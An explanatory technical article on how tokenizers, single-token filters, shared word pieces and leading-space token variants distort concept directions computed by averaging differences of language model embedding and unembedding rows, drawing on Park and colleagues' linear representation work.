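# How Tokenization Shapes Concept Directions Built from Language Model Vocabularies

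## How a concept direction is computed from a vocabulary

A concept direction is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents one change of meaning inside a language model, such as the change from male to female. Language models convert text into vectors and do all their computing on them. The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction among these vectors is called the linear representation hypothesis. It became prominent in 2013 with word-vector models, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly equal to the step from "man" to "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

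A researcher can estimate a concept direction from a language model's vocabulary, without any running text. The model stores a vector for each vocabulary entry. The researcher looks up the vectors of paired words, subtracts one from the other, and averages the differences over many pairs. But the vocabulary entries are tokens, and a token can be a whole word, a fragment of a word, or one of several entries for the same word. The average can therefore partly reflect how the words are written as well as what they mean.

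### Tokenizers and vocabularies

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary and can be a word, a piece of a word, a character or a byte. A token that forms only part of a word in the text is called a word piece.

The most common method for building a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, according to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025). It began in 1994 as a data compression technique, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words. The algorithm starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair of symbols in a training text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats this for a number of merges chosen by the designer, so the vocabulary size is the number of starting characters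 plus the number of merges. Frequent words usually end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces.

Sennrich and colleagues give a small example with a training dictionary of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". A dot marks the end of a word. The first four merges join r with the dot, l with o, lo with w, and e with r·. To split "lower", a word outside the dictionary, the tokenizer starts from characters and replays those merges in order:

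```
start      l  o  w  e  r  ·
merge 1    l  o  w  e  r·
merge 2    lo  w  e  r·
merge 3    low  e  r·
merge 4    low  er·
```

The result is two tokens, "low" and "er·". This split matches the grammar of the word, but the algorithm only counts symbols, so its splits don't always do so. In an example from *A Formal Perspective on Byte-Pair Encoding* (2023), five merges leave "picked" as pick + ed, "pickled" as pick + l + ed, and "pickles" as pick + l + e + s. Two forms of the verb "pickle" therefore have different numbers of tokens, three and four. A given tokenizer always splits a given string the same way because it applies the merges in a fixed order.

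Another widely used tool is SentencePiece (Kudo and Richardson, 2018), which is designed to train on raw text without first dividing it into words. It can run byte-pair encoding or an alternative called the unigram language model. SentencePiece treats the space as an ordinary symbol, written ▁, so a space can become part of a token. Which words stay whole depends on the trained vocabulary. Kudo and Richardson's first example splits "Hello world." into Hello, ▁wor, ld and the full stop, while their demonstration with a 1,000-entry vocabulary splits it into ▁He, ll, o, ▁world and the full stop.

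Many current tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so that they can handle any script. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes the tokenizer of Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model, as 256 single-byte symbols plus longer tokens formed by merging them. Its tokens average 4.35 bytes in English text. Vocabulary sizes vary widely, so a word that is one token in Google's Gemma-3 may be three in Meta's LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2, which is used in much of the research on concept directions, has 32,000 tokens. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 151,669 for Qwen3, and *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) lists about 128,000 for Llama-3 and 262,000 for Gemma-3.

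### Embedding rows and unembedding rows

A model uses its vocabulary at both input and output. At input, it looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding row. The model's layers then combine this vector with information from the surrounding text. The vector that the model computes at one position and one layer is called a hidden state. At output, the model compares the final hidden state with a second vector for each token, called the unembedding row, to score how likely that token is to come next. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, each row holds 4,096 numbers, so a table of 32,000 rows holds about 131 million.

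Some models use a single table for both reading and writing, which is called weight tying. In *Onóna*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) give an equation for each use of a shared table E. For reading, a token's vector is its row in E, and for writing, the list of scores is E multiplied by the final hidden state.

Tying saves one whole table, which matters most in small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pythia, a family of research models that does not tie its tables, the two tables make up about 73% of the smallest model's parameters and 9% at 2.8 billion parameters. Qwen3 uses the usual compromise, tying the tables in its 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameter versions and keeping them separate from 8 billion upward. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among tied models and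 DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 among untied ones.

### What the difference between two rows measures

The main theory of concept directions in unembedding rows comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. It starts from the rule by which a language model turns scores into probabilities, the softmax. Let λ(x) be the final hidden state after the text x, and γ(y) the unembedding row of token y. Then

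P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives the token's score. The exponential makes every score positive. To get probabilities, the model divides each result by the sum over the whole vocabulary. (Park and colleagues call λ(x) an "embedding", but it is a hidden state and should not be confused with an embedding row.)

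Now compare two possible next tokens, "king" and "queen". The sum over the vocabulary is the same for both, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other. Taking the logarithm leaves

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of "queen" against "king". For a given hidden state, it depends only on the difference vector γ(queen) − γ(king). For example, if the product on the right is 2, "queen" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "king". If the product is −2, the ratio is reversed. Another reason to work with differences is that adding the same vector to every unembedding row shifts all scores equally and leaves every probability unchanged, so the position of a single row has no fixed meaning.

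This reading is exact only when the model applies a plain softmax to plain scores. The models in *TokEval* (2026), for example, cap their scores with the function 15·tanh(score/15). Raw scores of 20 and 10 would become about 13.1 and 8.7, so the log-odds would be about 4.3 instead of the 10 given by the difference vector alone. The sign stays the same because the function never reverses the order of two scores. The design that Luo and colleagues propose departs further from the rule. It mixes the outputs of two softmax functions, so no single difference vector determines the log-odds. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory also covers only the last hidden state, so it guarantees nothing about directions in earlier layers.

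The more important restriction here is that y is a token. LLaMA-2's tokenizer splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding row of its own, and the model needs two steps to write it. Extending the derivation to this case, the log-odds of "princess" against the single token "queen" are

λ(x)·(γ(prin) − γ(queen)) + log P(cess | x, prin).

The second term depends on a new hidden state, which the model computes only after processing "prin", and on a new sum over the vocabulary, so subtracting two rows cannot produce it. The log-odds interpretation therefore holds for whole words only when each word is one token.

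### Averaging over counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is a pair of words meant to differ only in the concept of interest, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Ideally, the difference vectors of all the pairs for a concept point the same way and vary only in length. Park and colleagues prove that, in this case, a single direction determines the log-odds between the two words in every pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair.

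*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) examines why training might produce such parallel differences. It uses a simplified model of language in which a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts determines the next token. The paper shows that the differences for a concept become parallel, at least within a subspace, if a language model has learned the same log-odds for that concept in every context that doesn't determine it. It also shows that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves these differences toward being parallel on a simplified part of the training problem. The theory doesn't represent tokenization separately. It assigns a different token to each combination of concepts, so two tokens that differ only in a leading space would have to differ in one of these concepts.

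In a real model the differences are parallel only approximately, so Park and colleagues take an average. Suppose there are n pairs, with aᵢ the first token of pair i (say, "king") and bᵢ the second ("queen"). The estimator has two steps:

Δᵢ = γ(bᵢ) − γ(aᵢ), and Δ̄ = (1/n) Σ Δᵢ

concept direction = Δ̄ / length of Δ̄

The second step, normalization, discards the length of the average, which has no meaning of its own, and keeps the direction. Swapping the two words in every pair reverses the direction, so male⇒female becomes female⇒male.

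Park and colleagues applied this to 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, taking most of their word pairs from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a collection of analogies. They used a single-token filter, which keeps a pair only if each of its words is one token. The filter left few pairs for some concepts: 63 for singular⇒plural nouns, 11 for male⇒female, and 4 for pronoun⇒possessive.

Park and colleagues tested a direction by projecting each pair's difference vector onto it, which measures how far the difference points that way. If the pair being tested also helped form the average that defines the direction, the result is inflated. For example, if 11 difference vectors have equal length and are all at right angles to one another, each still has a projection of 1/√11, or about 30% of its length, onto the direction of their average, because it is part of that average. Park and colleagues avoided this with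 a leave-one-out estimate, recomputing the direction from the other n − 1 pairs each time. In the example, the leave-one-out projection is exactly zero.

For comparison, the differences between the words in 100,000 random pairs were also projected onto each concept's direction. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs aligned with the direction much more closely than the random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, as in "bus" and "seats".

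### The causal inner product

Length, projection and angle all depend on a choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors into one number. Training does not settle that choice. Any invertible linear change to the unembedding rows, matched by an opposite change to the hidden states, leaves every probability the same but can alter the angles between concept directions. Park and colleagues therefore look for a causal inner product, one that makes two concepts orthogonal (at right angles) whenever they can vary independently, as gender and language can. They assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across tokens drawn evenly from the vocabulary, make a simplifying choice of scale, and arrive at

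⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows. Using this formula is equivalent to whitening the rows, that is, changing coordinates so that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlations, and then taking the ordinary dot product. Each token counts once in the covariance, however rare it is and whether or not it is a word. The normalization and projections in the LLaMA-2 experiments all use this inner product.

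### What averaging removes and what it keeps

The estimator works as intended if the pairs have nothing in common except the concept. The derivation below shows what happens when they also share a mismatch in tokenization. It is a piece of arithmetic and not a published measurement. Write each difference vector as

Δᵢ = kᵢc + tᵢ + rᵢ.

The concept component is kᵢc, where c is the concept's true direction and kᵢ is a positive number that varies by pair. The tokenization component tᵢ comes from how the two words are tokenized. For instance, if a word list pairs the token for "king" with a leading space and the token for "queen" without one, the difference includes a shift from tokens with a leading space to tokens without one. The remainder rᵢ is everything else, such as differences in meaning unrelated to the concept, differences in word frequency, and noise from training.

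Next, split the tokenization component into a part s that repeats in every pair and a part uᵢ that varies from pair to pair and averages to zero. With k̄ as the average of the kᵢ, the mean difference is

Δ̄ = k̄c + s + (1/n) Σ uᵢ + (1/n) Σ rᵢ.

The repeated mismatch s keeps its full size in the average, because the sum contains n copies of it and is then divided by n. The varying parts uᵢ shrink. If they are unrelated across pairs and have root-mean-square length σ, the cross terms in the squared length of their sum cancel on average, so the expected squared length is nσ² for the sum and σ²/n for the average. They therefore contribute a length of about σ/√n to the mean difference. For the pair counts above, that is 50% of σ for 4 pairs, 30% for 11 and 13% for 63. The same holds for the remainders if they too are unrelated across pairs and average to zero.

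Adding more pairs therefore reduces scatter but does not reduce s. With enough pairs, the estimate approaches k̄c + s, and normalization only rescales this sum. For example, if s is perpendicular to the concept part and half as long, the estimated direction ends up about 27 degrees from the true one, however many pairs are used. A mismatch that appears in only 5 of 11 pairs, always in the same direction, contributes 5/11 of its size to the average.

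Leave-one-out projection does not detect this problem, because the remaining pairs also contain s and the held-out pair still aligns with them. Comparing the counterfactual pairs with random pairs does not help either, because most random pairs lack the shared mismatch, so s can widen the gap between the two groups. A large leave-one-out projection is good evidence that the pairs share something, but part of what they share could be a difference in spacing or spelling.

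Remainders can also repeat across word pairs. In LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found that their frequent⇒infrequent direction overlapped strongly, under the ordinary dot product, with many concepts that should be independent of it, plausibly because the second word in a pair is often the rarer one. The causal inner product made these overlaps much smaller, but correcting for one kind of shared difference may not correct for others.

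The three parts cannot be identified from a single difference vector. Separating them requires comparing pairs that have the same meaning but different tokenization. The model has to produce the right written form of the next token as well as the right meaning, so the tokenization component is not a fault in the model. It becomes an error only when a researcher labels the whole average "gender".

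### Why results for the two tables are not interchangeable

A researcher can apply the same subtraction and averaging to embedding rows, and the decomposition still works because it is only arithmetic. The log-odds interpretation does not carry over, because embedding rows feed the model's first layer and, in an untied model, play no part in the softmax. *Rethinking Weight Tying* (2026) notes that when the embedding and unembedding tables are misaligned, the same direction can correspond to different tokens in each table.

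The available measurements suggest that the two tables are usually misaligned. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, compared each token's two rows in several untied models and found them largely orthogonal. Lopardo and colleagues found average cosines (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) of 0.012 in an untied version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. Low cosines might only mean that the tables use different coordinates, so the researchers also fitted the best linear map from one table to the other. This raised the cosines to 0.574 and 0.518, still well short of a match. These averages over individual tokens do not directly measure whether a concept direction transfers, but they indicate that the tables are not linear copies of each other. If they were, parallel differences in one would guarantee parallel differences in the other.

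In a tied model the embedding and unembedding rows are identical, but the distinction matters when results from that model are applied to an untied one. Lopardo and colleagues compared the shared table of a tied OLMo-1B with both tables of the untied version. After linear alignment, the shared table had a cosine similarity of 0.719 with the unembedding table and 0.525 with the embedding table. They attribute this to early training, when about 70% of the training signal reaching the shared table comes from its output role. They compared only one training run of each kind, and the two runs used different versions of the data, but GPT-Neo and Pythia show the same pattern. Findings from a tied table are therefore more likely to apply to an untied model's unembedding rows than to its embedding rows.

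An untied model can be checked with little compute by estimating the direction separately in each table from the same pairs, then running the leave-one-out test within each table. The cosine between the two estimates would be less informative, since even a single token's two rows are nearly orthogonal.

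## Split words and tokens shared between words

Averaging difference vectors requires one row for each word, but some words don't have their own row. In an appendix, Park and colleagues describe two ways this happens in LLaMA-2. The tokenizer splits some words, such as "princess", into several tokens, so they have no single row. Other words share a row with longer words. The French words "bas" (low) and "est" (east) are each a single token, but the tokenizer also uses these tokens to begin "basalt", "basin", "estuary" and "estrogen". Park and colleagues handle split words with the single-token filter. They have no remedy for shared tokens, which they say add a lot of noise to their results.

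### What the single-token filter leaves

Of the 27 concepts in the LLaMA-2 experiments, 18 take their word pairs from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 50 pairs for each of 40 relations (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016, *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*). For each of these 18 concepts, subtracting the number of pairs that Park and colleagues used from 50 gives a rough count of the pairs that the single-token filter removed.

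| Relation | Example | Pairs left out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| verb⇒past form | accept, accepted | 47 |
| verb⇒third person | accept, accepts | 32 |
| adjective⇒comparative | bad, worse | 19 |
| adjective⇒adverb in -ly | according, accordingly | 18 |
| verb⇒noun in -er | begin, beginner | 14 |
| male⇒female | actor, actress | 11 |
| verb⇒noun in -ment | agree, agreement | 11 |
| adjective⇒superlative | bad, worst | 9 |
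| verb⇒noun in -tion | compile, compilation | 8 |
| verb⇒adjective in -able | accept, acceptable | 6 |
| adjective⇒un + adjective | able, unable | 5 |

The comparison is approximate because the test set accepts more than one answer for some words. Plurals keep a larger share of their pairs than most relations. The test set has one list of regular plurals and another of plurals with spelling changes, such as "wife" and "wives". Together the lists contain about 100 pairs, of which 63 are left for noun⇒plural.

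The most pairs are lost in relations where a prefix or suffix makes a new word. Across the six relations of this kind, 62 of 300 pairs remain, compared with 200 of 300 across the six that only change the form of a verb.

Byte-pair encoding explains much of this pattern. Rare words tend not to have their own token because the vocabulary fills up before the algorithm completes their merges. Long words need more merges, and derived words are usually longer and rarer than the words they come from. Every "unable" in a text contains the letters of "able", so "unable" can never be the more frequent string. The filter also works on whole pairs, so removing "princess" removes "prince" as well. "Actress" is also a derived word, but it is a single token in LLaMA-2, so its pair remains.

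The words in these lists were less likely than most to be split. For the grammatical relations, Gladkova and colleagues had chosen the 50 most frequent pairs in a corpus of about 5 billion words. A researcher who starts with less common words will probably lose more of them to splitting.

A short list of pairs gives a noisier average, but the number of pairs does not determine whether a direction appears. The only concept that failed in LLaMA-2, thing⇒part, had 13 pairs, more than un + adjective or male⇒female.

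A weak direction for derived words does not necessarily result from tokenization. Gladkova and colleagues tested vector arithmetic on GloVe, an older model that stores one vector for each whole word and so never splits words. Derived words were still much harder than inflected ones, and only three of the ten derivational relations reached 20% accuracy.

The filter is useful because the log-odds interpretation is exact only for single tokens. It may also reduce the influence of word frequency, because both words in a remaining pair must be fairly common. However, the result describes only common words. Leave-one-out testing cannot show whether the direction applies to less common words, because the held-out pairs have passed the same filter. Park and colleagues also applied the filter to the translation pairs they used to collect test sentences from Wikipedia. Their experiments therefore support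 a male⇒female direction for words like "actress" but do not show whether it fits "princess".

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the method works only for concepts that can be distinguished by a pair of single tokens. It gives sycophancy and truthfulness as examples of important concepts that are hard to define this way.

### Why the pair list changes with the tokenizer

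Which pairs are usable depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) explains that one tokenizer may store "dogs" as a single token while another splits it into "dog" and "s". The vocabulary also depends on the text used to build it, so a tokenizer built from web pages is more likely to have a token for the typo "teh" than one built from edited text. Other differences come from rules that apply before any merging. GPT-2's tokenizer always splits "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", whereas the tokenizer of BLOOM, a multilingual model, allows "we'll" to be a single token.

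Vocabulary size is the most visible difference. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens, and Gemma-2B, which Park and colleagues also examined, has about 256,000. Larger vocabularies have room for more rare words, but Gladkova and colleagues counted 301,949 different words, ignoring capitalization, that occur at least 100 times in their English corpus, which is more than either vocabulary could hold.

Much of the extra space in a large vocabulary can go to other languages, so a vocabulary with eight times as many tokens doesn't necessarily have eight times as many English words. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of Google's T5, whose vocabulary grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens in the multilingual version, mT5.

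The share of Chinese characters that are single tokens varies widely between tokenizers. In *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, Haslett (2025) ran 4,895 characters through three tokenizers. Subtracting the characters that each one split leaves 528 single-token characters (11%) for GPT-4, 1,786 (36%) for Llama 3 and 2,091 (43%) for GPT-4o. Llama 3 has only about 28% more tokens than GPT-4 but more than three times as many of these single-token characters, apparently because its developers extended GPT-4's vocabulary with common Chinese characters, among other tokens. The relative difference would be larger for pairs. If the two characters in a pair were independent draws from this list, a filter that requires both to be single tokens would keep about 1% of pairs for GPT-4 and 18% for GPT-4o.

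This complicates comparisons between models. If male⇒female looks cleaner in Gemma than in LLaMA-2, Gemma may represent gender better, or its list of pairs may just be longer. Using only the pairs that pass the filter in both models rules out a difference in list length, but leaves an even shorter list.

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that would allow a closer test. The models have the same architecture and training recipe but different tokenizers, and any token that appears in several vocabularies started from the same vector in each of those models. A researcher could estimate one concept from the same word pairs in every model whose tokenizer has a token for each word, which excludes the model that uses single bytes as tokens. The comparison would be imperfect because each model was trained on the same number of tokens and therefore on a different amount of text, about 471 gigabytes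 with Gemma-2's tokenizer and about 278 with a tokenizer called Comma.

### How much of a dictionary the filter covers

The share of words that are single tokens is much lower when the words come from a large dictionary. Open Multilingual WordNet is a database that organizes words in many languages by meaning. In most of the models researchers have checked, fewer than 1% of its lemmas (dictionary forms) are single tokens.

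That figure does not describe ordinary English. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could cover at most 3.2% of a list of a million lemmas, even if every token were a lemma. The database also includes phrases, which most tokenizers cannot store as single tokens because they split text at spaces before merging. Even a phrase as common as "New York" stays in at least two pieces.

Common English words are much more likely to be single tokens. Since 200 of the 300 verb-form pairs survived in LLaMA-2, at least two-thirds of the words on each side of those lists must be single tokens. The under-1% figure matters more to researchers who want directions for thousands of concepts or many languages. They need a way to give split words a vector, such as averaging each word's token rows or keeping the rows as an ordered sequence.

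### One row for several words

Neither the single-token filter nor a dictionary check removes shared tokens such as "bas" and "est". Gladkova and colleagues removed words with more than one part of speech from their grammatical lists, to avoid pairs like "walk" and "walks" that could be nouns or verbs. This handles words with several meanings, but it does not identify words that a tokenizer also uses to spell the start of unrelated words.

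The effect on the row follows from the softmax rule. What follows is a derivation, not a published measurement. Assume that the tokenizer always splits a given word in the same way. The probability of the token "bas" is then the total probability of every word that starts with it:

P(bas | x) = P("bas" as a word | x) + P("basalt" | x) + P("basin" | x) + …

The difference between the rows for "bas" and another token therefore gives the log-odds of this whole group of words. Nearly all of the group's total probability may come from the French word in a French sentence, and most of it from "basalt" in a text about volcanoes.

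Now imagine that each word w in the group had its own row γ_w. To give the group the same total probability, the shared token would need the score

log Σ exp(λ(x)·γ_w),

where the sum runs over the words in the group. One row cannot produce this score in every context, because a row's score changes in a straight line as the hidden state changes and this expression does not. For small changes around a given hidden state, the best row is the average of the γ_w, weighted by how likely each word is in that context. It is close to the row for French "bas" in one place and close to the row for "basalt" in another. The model has to use the same vector for both.

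Training builds that vector through many small updates. When "bas" is the correct next token, gradient descent moves its row toward the current hidden state in proportion to 1 − P(bas | x). When another token is correct, the row moves away from the hidden state in proportion to P(bas | x). The row is therefore fitted to every context in which "bas" comes next, whatever word it belongs to. Frequent uses have more influence, as do uses that the model still predicts poorly. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text was in English, so English words could considerably affect a row that a researcher treats as French.

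A shared token's row may be closer to a sum than to an average. If the hidden states for French text and for geology text point in very different directions, the row can contain a part suited to each, with little interference between them. This works well for prediction, but subtracting another row leaves both parts in the difference vector, including the one unrelated to the concept.

As a toy example, suppose the unwanted part of a pair's difference vector is as long as the correct difference vector and perpendicular to it. The pair's difference vector is then 45 degrees off. If every pair has such an unwanted part, all in unrelated directions, averaging reduces the error to about 17 degrees for 11 pairs and about 8 degrees for the 46 pairs that Park and colleagues used for English⇒French.

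The unwanted parts can be treated as noise if they are unrelated across pairs, but they might not be. If many French words on a list also begin English words, their rows could share a component typical of the start of an English word. Averaging would not remove this component, because it would repeat from pair to pair.

Park and colleagues are right that nothing can separate a token's uses from its finished row alone, but a researcher can still avoid the worst cases by keeping only tokens that are mostly whole words. Finding them would mean running the tokenizer over a large text and counting how often a token such as "est" stands alone and how often another piece of the same word follows it. This filter would shorten an already short list, so it makes most sense for concepts with many pairs, such as noun⇒plural. The counts would also depend on the tokenizer. If a larger vocabulary has a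 separate token for "basalt", the row for "bas" is no longer used for that word.

### Word beginnings among a model's predictions

Shared tokens also affect how researchers interpret experimental results. Park and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 the text "The prince matured and eventually became the" and then moved its final hidden state in the male⇒female direction by increasing amounts. At each step they listed the five most likely next tokens. The lists included "em" and "r", which they identify as the beginnings of words such as "emperor", "ruler" and "royal". The table below tracks four tokens across the steps. A dash means the token was not in the top five.

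| Token | No change | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1st | 1st | 4th | – | – |
| queen | – | – | 5th | 1st | 1st |
| em | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 5th |
| r | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd | – |

Both word pieces were already in the top five before the intervention. They reached the top two places at the middle setting, when "king" had fallen and "queen" had not yet risen far.

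The middle result is hard to interpret in terms of gender. "Emperor" and "empress" both start with "em", and if the tokenizer splits both words there, they differ only from the next token onward, which the table of single predictions does not include. To find out, a researcher would have to append "em" to the text, apply the same change to the hidden state, and look at the next prediction. "Ruler" and "royal" are not gendered, so "r" is little evidence either way.

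The piece "r" also shows that a shared row can have an unexpected component along a concept direction. It started below "leader" and overtook it at the first step. By the log-odds rule, this can happen only if the row for "r" has a slightly larger component in the male⇒female direction than the row for "leader". The row for "r" is shared by every word whose first token is "r", so there is no reason to expect its component to reflect the gender of "ruler".

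### Whether word pieces affect meaning

Haslett's experiments suggest that the rows for word pieces carry some meaning beyond spelling, at least in GPT-4, GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The experiments test the models' answers to questions and do not examine any vectors.

Most of the experiments use Chinese characters, because these allow a clean comparison. Many characters contain a semantic radical, a component that hints at the character's meaning. The characters for "tea" and "stem" both contain the radical for grass. Computers usually store a Chinese character as three bytes, and the standard encoding groups characters by radical, so characters with the same radical often start with the same bytes. When a tokenizer splits such characters, they often also start with the same token. The match is imperfect, so some pairs share a first token but not a radical,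 and others share a radical but not a first token.

Haslett asked the models to rate how similar two characters are in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sharing a first token raised the rating by 0.59 points in GPT-4, 0.26 in GPT-4o and 0.74 in Llama 3.1. These figures control for shared radicals and for similarity in meaning as measured by FastText, an older word-vector model that does not use these models' tokens. In another task, where the models had to pick the odd one out of five characters, they were less likely to pick a character that started with the same token as the other four.

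Chinese writing is unusual, so Haslett also tested suffixes in 12 European languages. In one English example, the tokenizer ends "fermenting", "professing", "captioning" and "enveloping" with the token "ing", but it ends "whimpering" with "pering". All five words have the same suffix, so none of them should stand out for its grammar. GPT-4 and GPT-4o nevertheless chose the word with the different last token 34% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did so 26% of the time. When the last token matched, all three stayed close to the 20% expected by chance. The effect was clear in English for all three models, but for Llama 3.1 it was not statistically significant in five of the 12 languages.

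Haslett cautions that the experiments present words and characters on their own, and that surrounding text would probably weaken the effect. Other researchers have found that a model's early layers combine the pieces of a word into a representation of the whole, a process called detokenization. Haslett also notes that the results are compatible with this process, and that the experiments do not show whether the pieces influence meaning each time a model reads a word or influenced what the model learned about the word during training.

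The row of a word piece probably has some meaning, which comes from all the words that contain it. A vector for "princess" built from "prin" and "cess" would then include associations from other words with those pieces, and subtracting "prince" to get a concept direction would not necessarily remove them.

Larger vocabularies would reduce this borrowing, but a token that covers a whole word hides how the word is built. When Haslett asked GPT-4 whether two characters share a radical, it gave the correct "yes" an average probability of 99% if each character was three tokens and 22% if each was one. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since split characters with the same radical nearly always share a first token too. Still, the single-token characters were more common, which should have made them easier. Relations such as adjective⇒un + adjective, where the spelling carries the meaning,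 may therefore be harder for a model to learn from the words that pass the single-token filter.

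## Tokens with and without a leading space

The single-token filter ensures that each word in a pair has a row, but many common words have two. *Lost in Space* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) gives the example of "culture" in Llama 3.1, which is entry 7829 with a leading space and entry 70905 without one. Such tokens, called space variants, look identical to a reader, but each has its own embedding and unembedding rows. A researcher who wants the row for "king" therefore has to choose between two tokens, written ▁king and king below. If one word of a pair is represented by the token with a space and the other by the token without one, the difference vector also includes the effect of the space.

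### Why vocabularies store both

Most English words follow a space. If the space were always a separate token, a sentence of n words would need up to 2n − 1 tokens, so most tokenizers attach each space to the word after it. The drawback is that the same word needs a different token when no space comes before it. Land and Meister (2026) illustrate this with "to be or not to be". The tokenizer cl100k, which OpenAI built for GPT-4, uses the token without a space for the first "to" and the token with a space for the second.

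These duplicates arise automatically because byte-pair encoding treats ▁king and king as different strings and gives each a token if it is frequent enough. The rule for attaching spaces varies between tokenizers. According to *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o's tokenizer can attach any single character that is not a letter or digit to the start of a word, so an opening bracket can also become part of a token. Llama 3.1's tokenizer keeps the space before a digit as a separate token, so its digits have no space variants.

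When the word "king" follows "the", its token is normally ▁king. The token king, without the leading space, appears after an opening quotation mark, a bracket or a line break, and at the start of a text. It can also appear inside a longer word if the tokenizer splits the word just before those letters. Its row therefore represents both the word "king" and a word piece unrelated to royalty. The token ▁king always begins a word, but that word may be longer, just as "bas" can begin "basalt".

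The softmax rule shows why the two unembedding rows have to differ:

log [P(▁king | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(▁king) − γ(king)).

After "the", the model has to score the variant of a word with a leading space much higher than the variant without one, and after an opening quotation mark it has to score it lower. The same hidden state also has to favor ▁queen over queen and ▁house over house. The simplest way to meet these requirements is for the difference between the two variants' vectors to share a component across words. This is a derivation, but it agrees with the theory of Jiang and colleagues, in which a leading space would count as a concept with its own direction.

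### Which variant a tokenizer returns

LLaMA-2's tokenizer adds a space to the start of a string before splitting it, so it encodes "king" as ▁king. According to a comment in Hugging Face's LLaMA code, the underlying SentencePiece model always adds this space. One side effect, described in PyTorch's documentation, is that encoding two strings separately generally gives different tokens from encoding them joined together.

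Byte-level tokenizers normally don't add a space to the start of a string. The forum thread *BPE tokenizers and spaces before words* explains that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes the first word without a leading space unless the user turns on an option to add one. Llama 3 also has a byte-level tokenizer, so by default it encodes the string "king" as the token without a leading space.

This choice is easy to miss in code. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, a teaching script, passes "he" and "she" to a tokenizer, takes the first token of each, and subtracts one row from the other. With a byte-level tokenizer in its default setting, both rows are for tokens without a leading space. LLaMA-2's tokenizer adds a start-of-text marker and a leading space, so the same code, changed to skip the marker, would use tokens with a space. Comparing the two directions would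 then mix the difference between the models with the difference between tokens with and without a space.

Decoding the tokens does not always show which variant the code used. In the thread *Llama2 tokenizer duplicate ids*, a user asks why entries 319 and 29909 both decode to "A". Entry 319 is ▁A, but the leading space is visible only when the user prints the entry as the vocabulary stores it. The safest method is to look up this stored form. SentencePiece vocabularies write the space as ▁ and GPT-2-style vocabularies write it as Ġ, so "king" with a leading space appears as ▁king or Ġking.

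The default also affects the single-token filter. Land and Meister found 5,178 words that cl100k stores as one token in one form, with or without a leading space, but splits in the other. For 89% of them, the split form has two pieces. For example, "together" is a single token with a space but becomes "to" and "gether" without it. Two researchers using the same word list and model can therefore end up with different pairs if only one of them adds a leading space.

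### How far apart the variants are

To measure how a leading space affects embedding rows, Hamilton and Mimno extracted every token that appears both with and without one from the vocabularies of four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi 3). Tokens in such pairs make up 22% to 32% of the Phi, Llama and Qwen vocabularies and 40% of Gemma's. Land and Meister found a similar range, 18% to 39%, in tokenizers they trained for six languages, with about 25% for English and 39% for Korean under byte-pair encoding.

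For Llama 3.1, Hamilton and Mimno then compared the two embedding rows in each pair, and 20,000 random pairs of rows for reference.

| Average cosine between embedding rows | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Space variants | 0.369 | 0.386 |
| Random pairs | 0.016 | 0.008 |

Tokens that differ only in a leading space are much more similar to each other than random tokens are, but they are far from interchangeable. They are only slightly more similar in the larger model, with an effect size of 0.13 standard deviations.

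To see what a cosine of 0.369 means for subtraction, suppose that all rows have length 1. This is an illustration, not a measurement, because real rows vary in length. The distance between two vectors of length 1 is √(2 − 2·cosine). For the 8-billion-parameter model this gives

space variants: √(2 − 2·0.369) ≈ 1.12

random tokens: √(2 − 2·0.016) ≈ 1.40.

Adding or removing only the leading space therefore moves a token's vector about 80% as far as replacing the token with a random one. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figure is about 79%.

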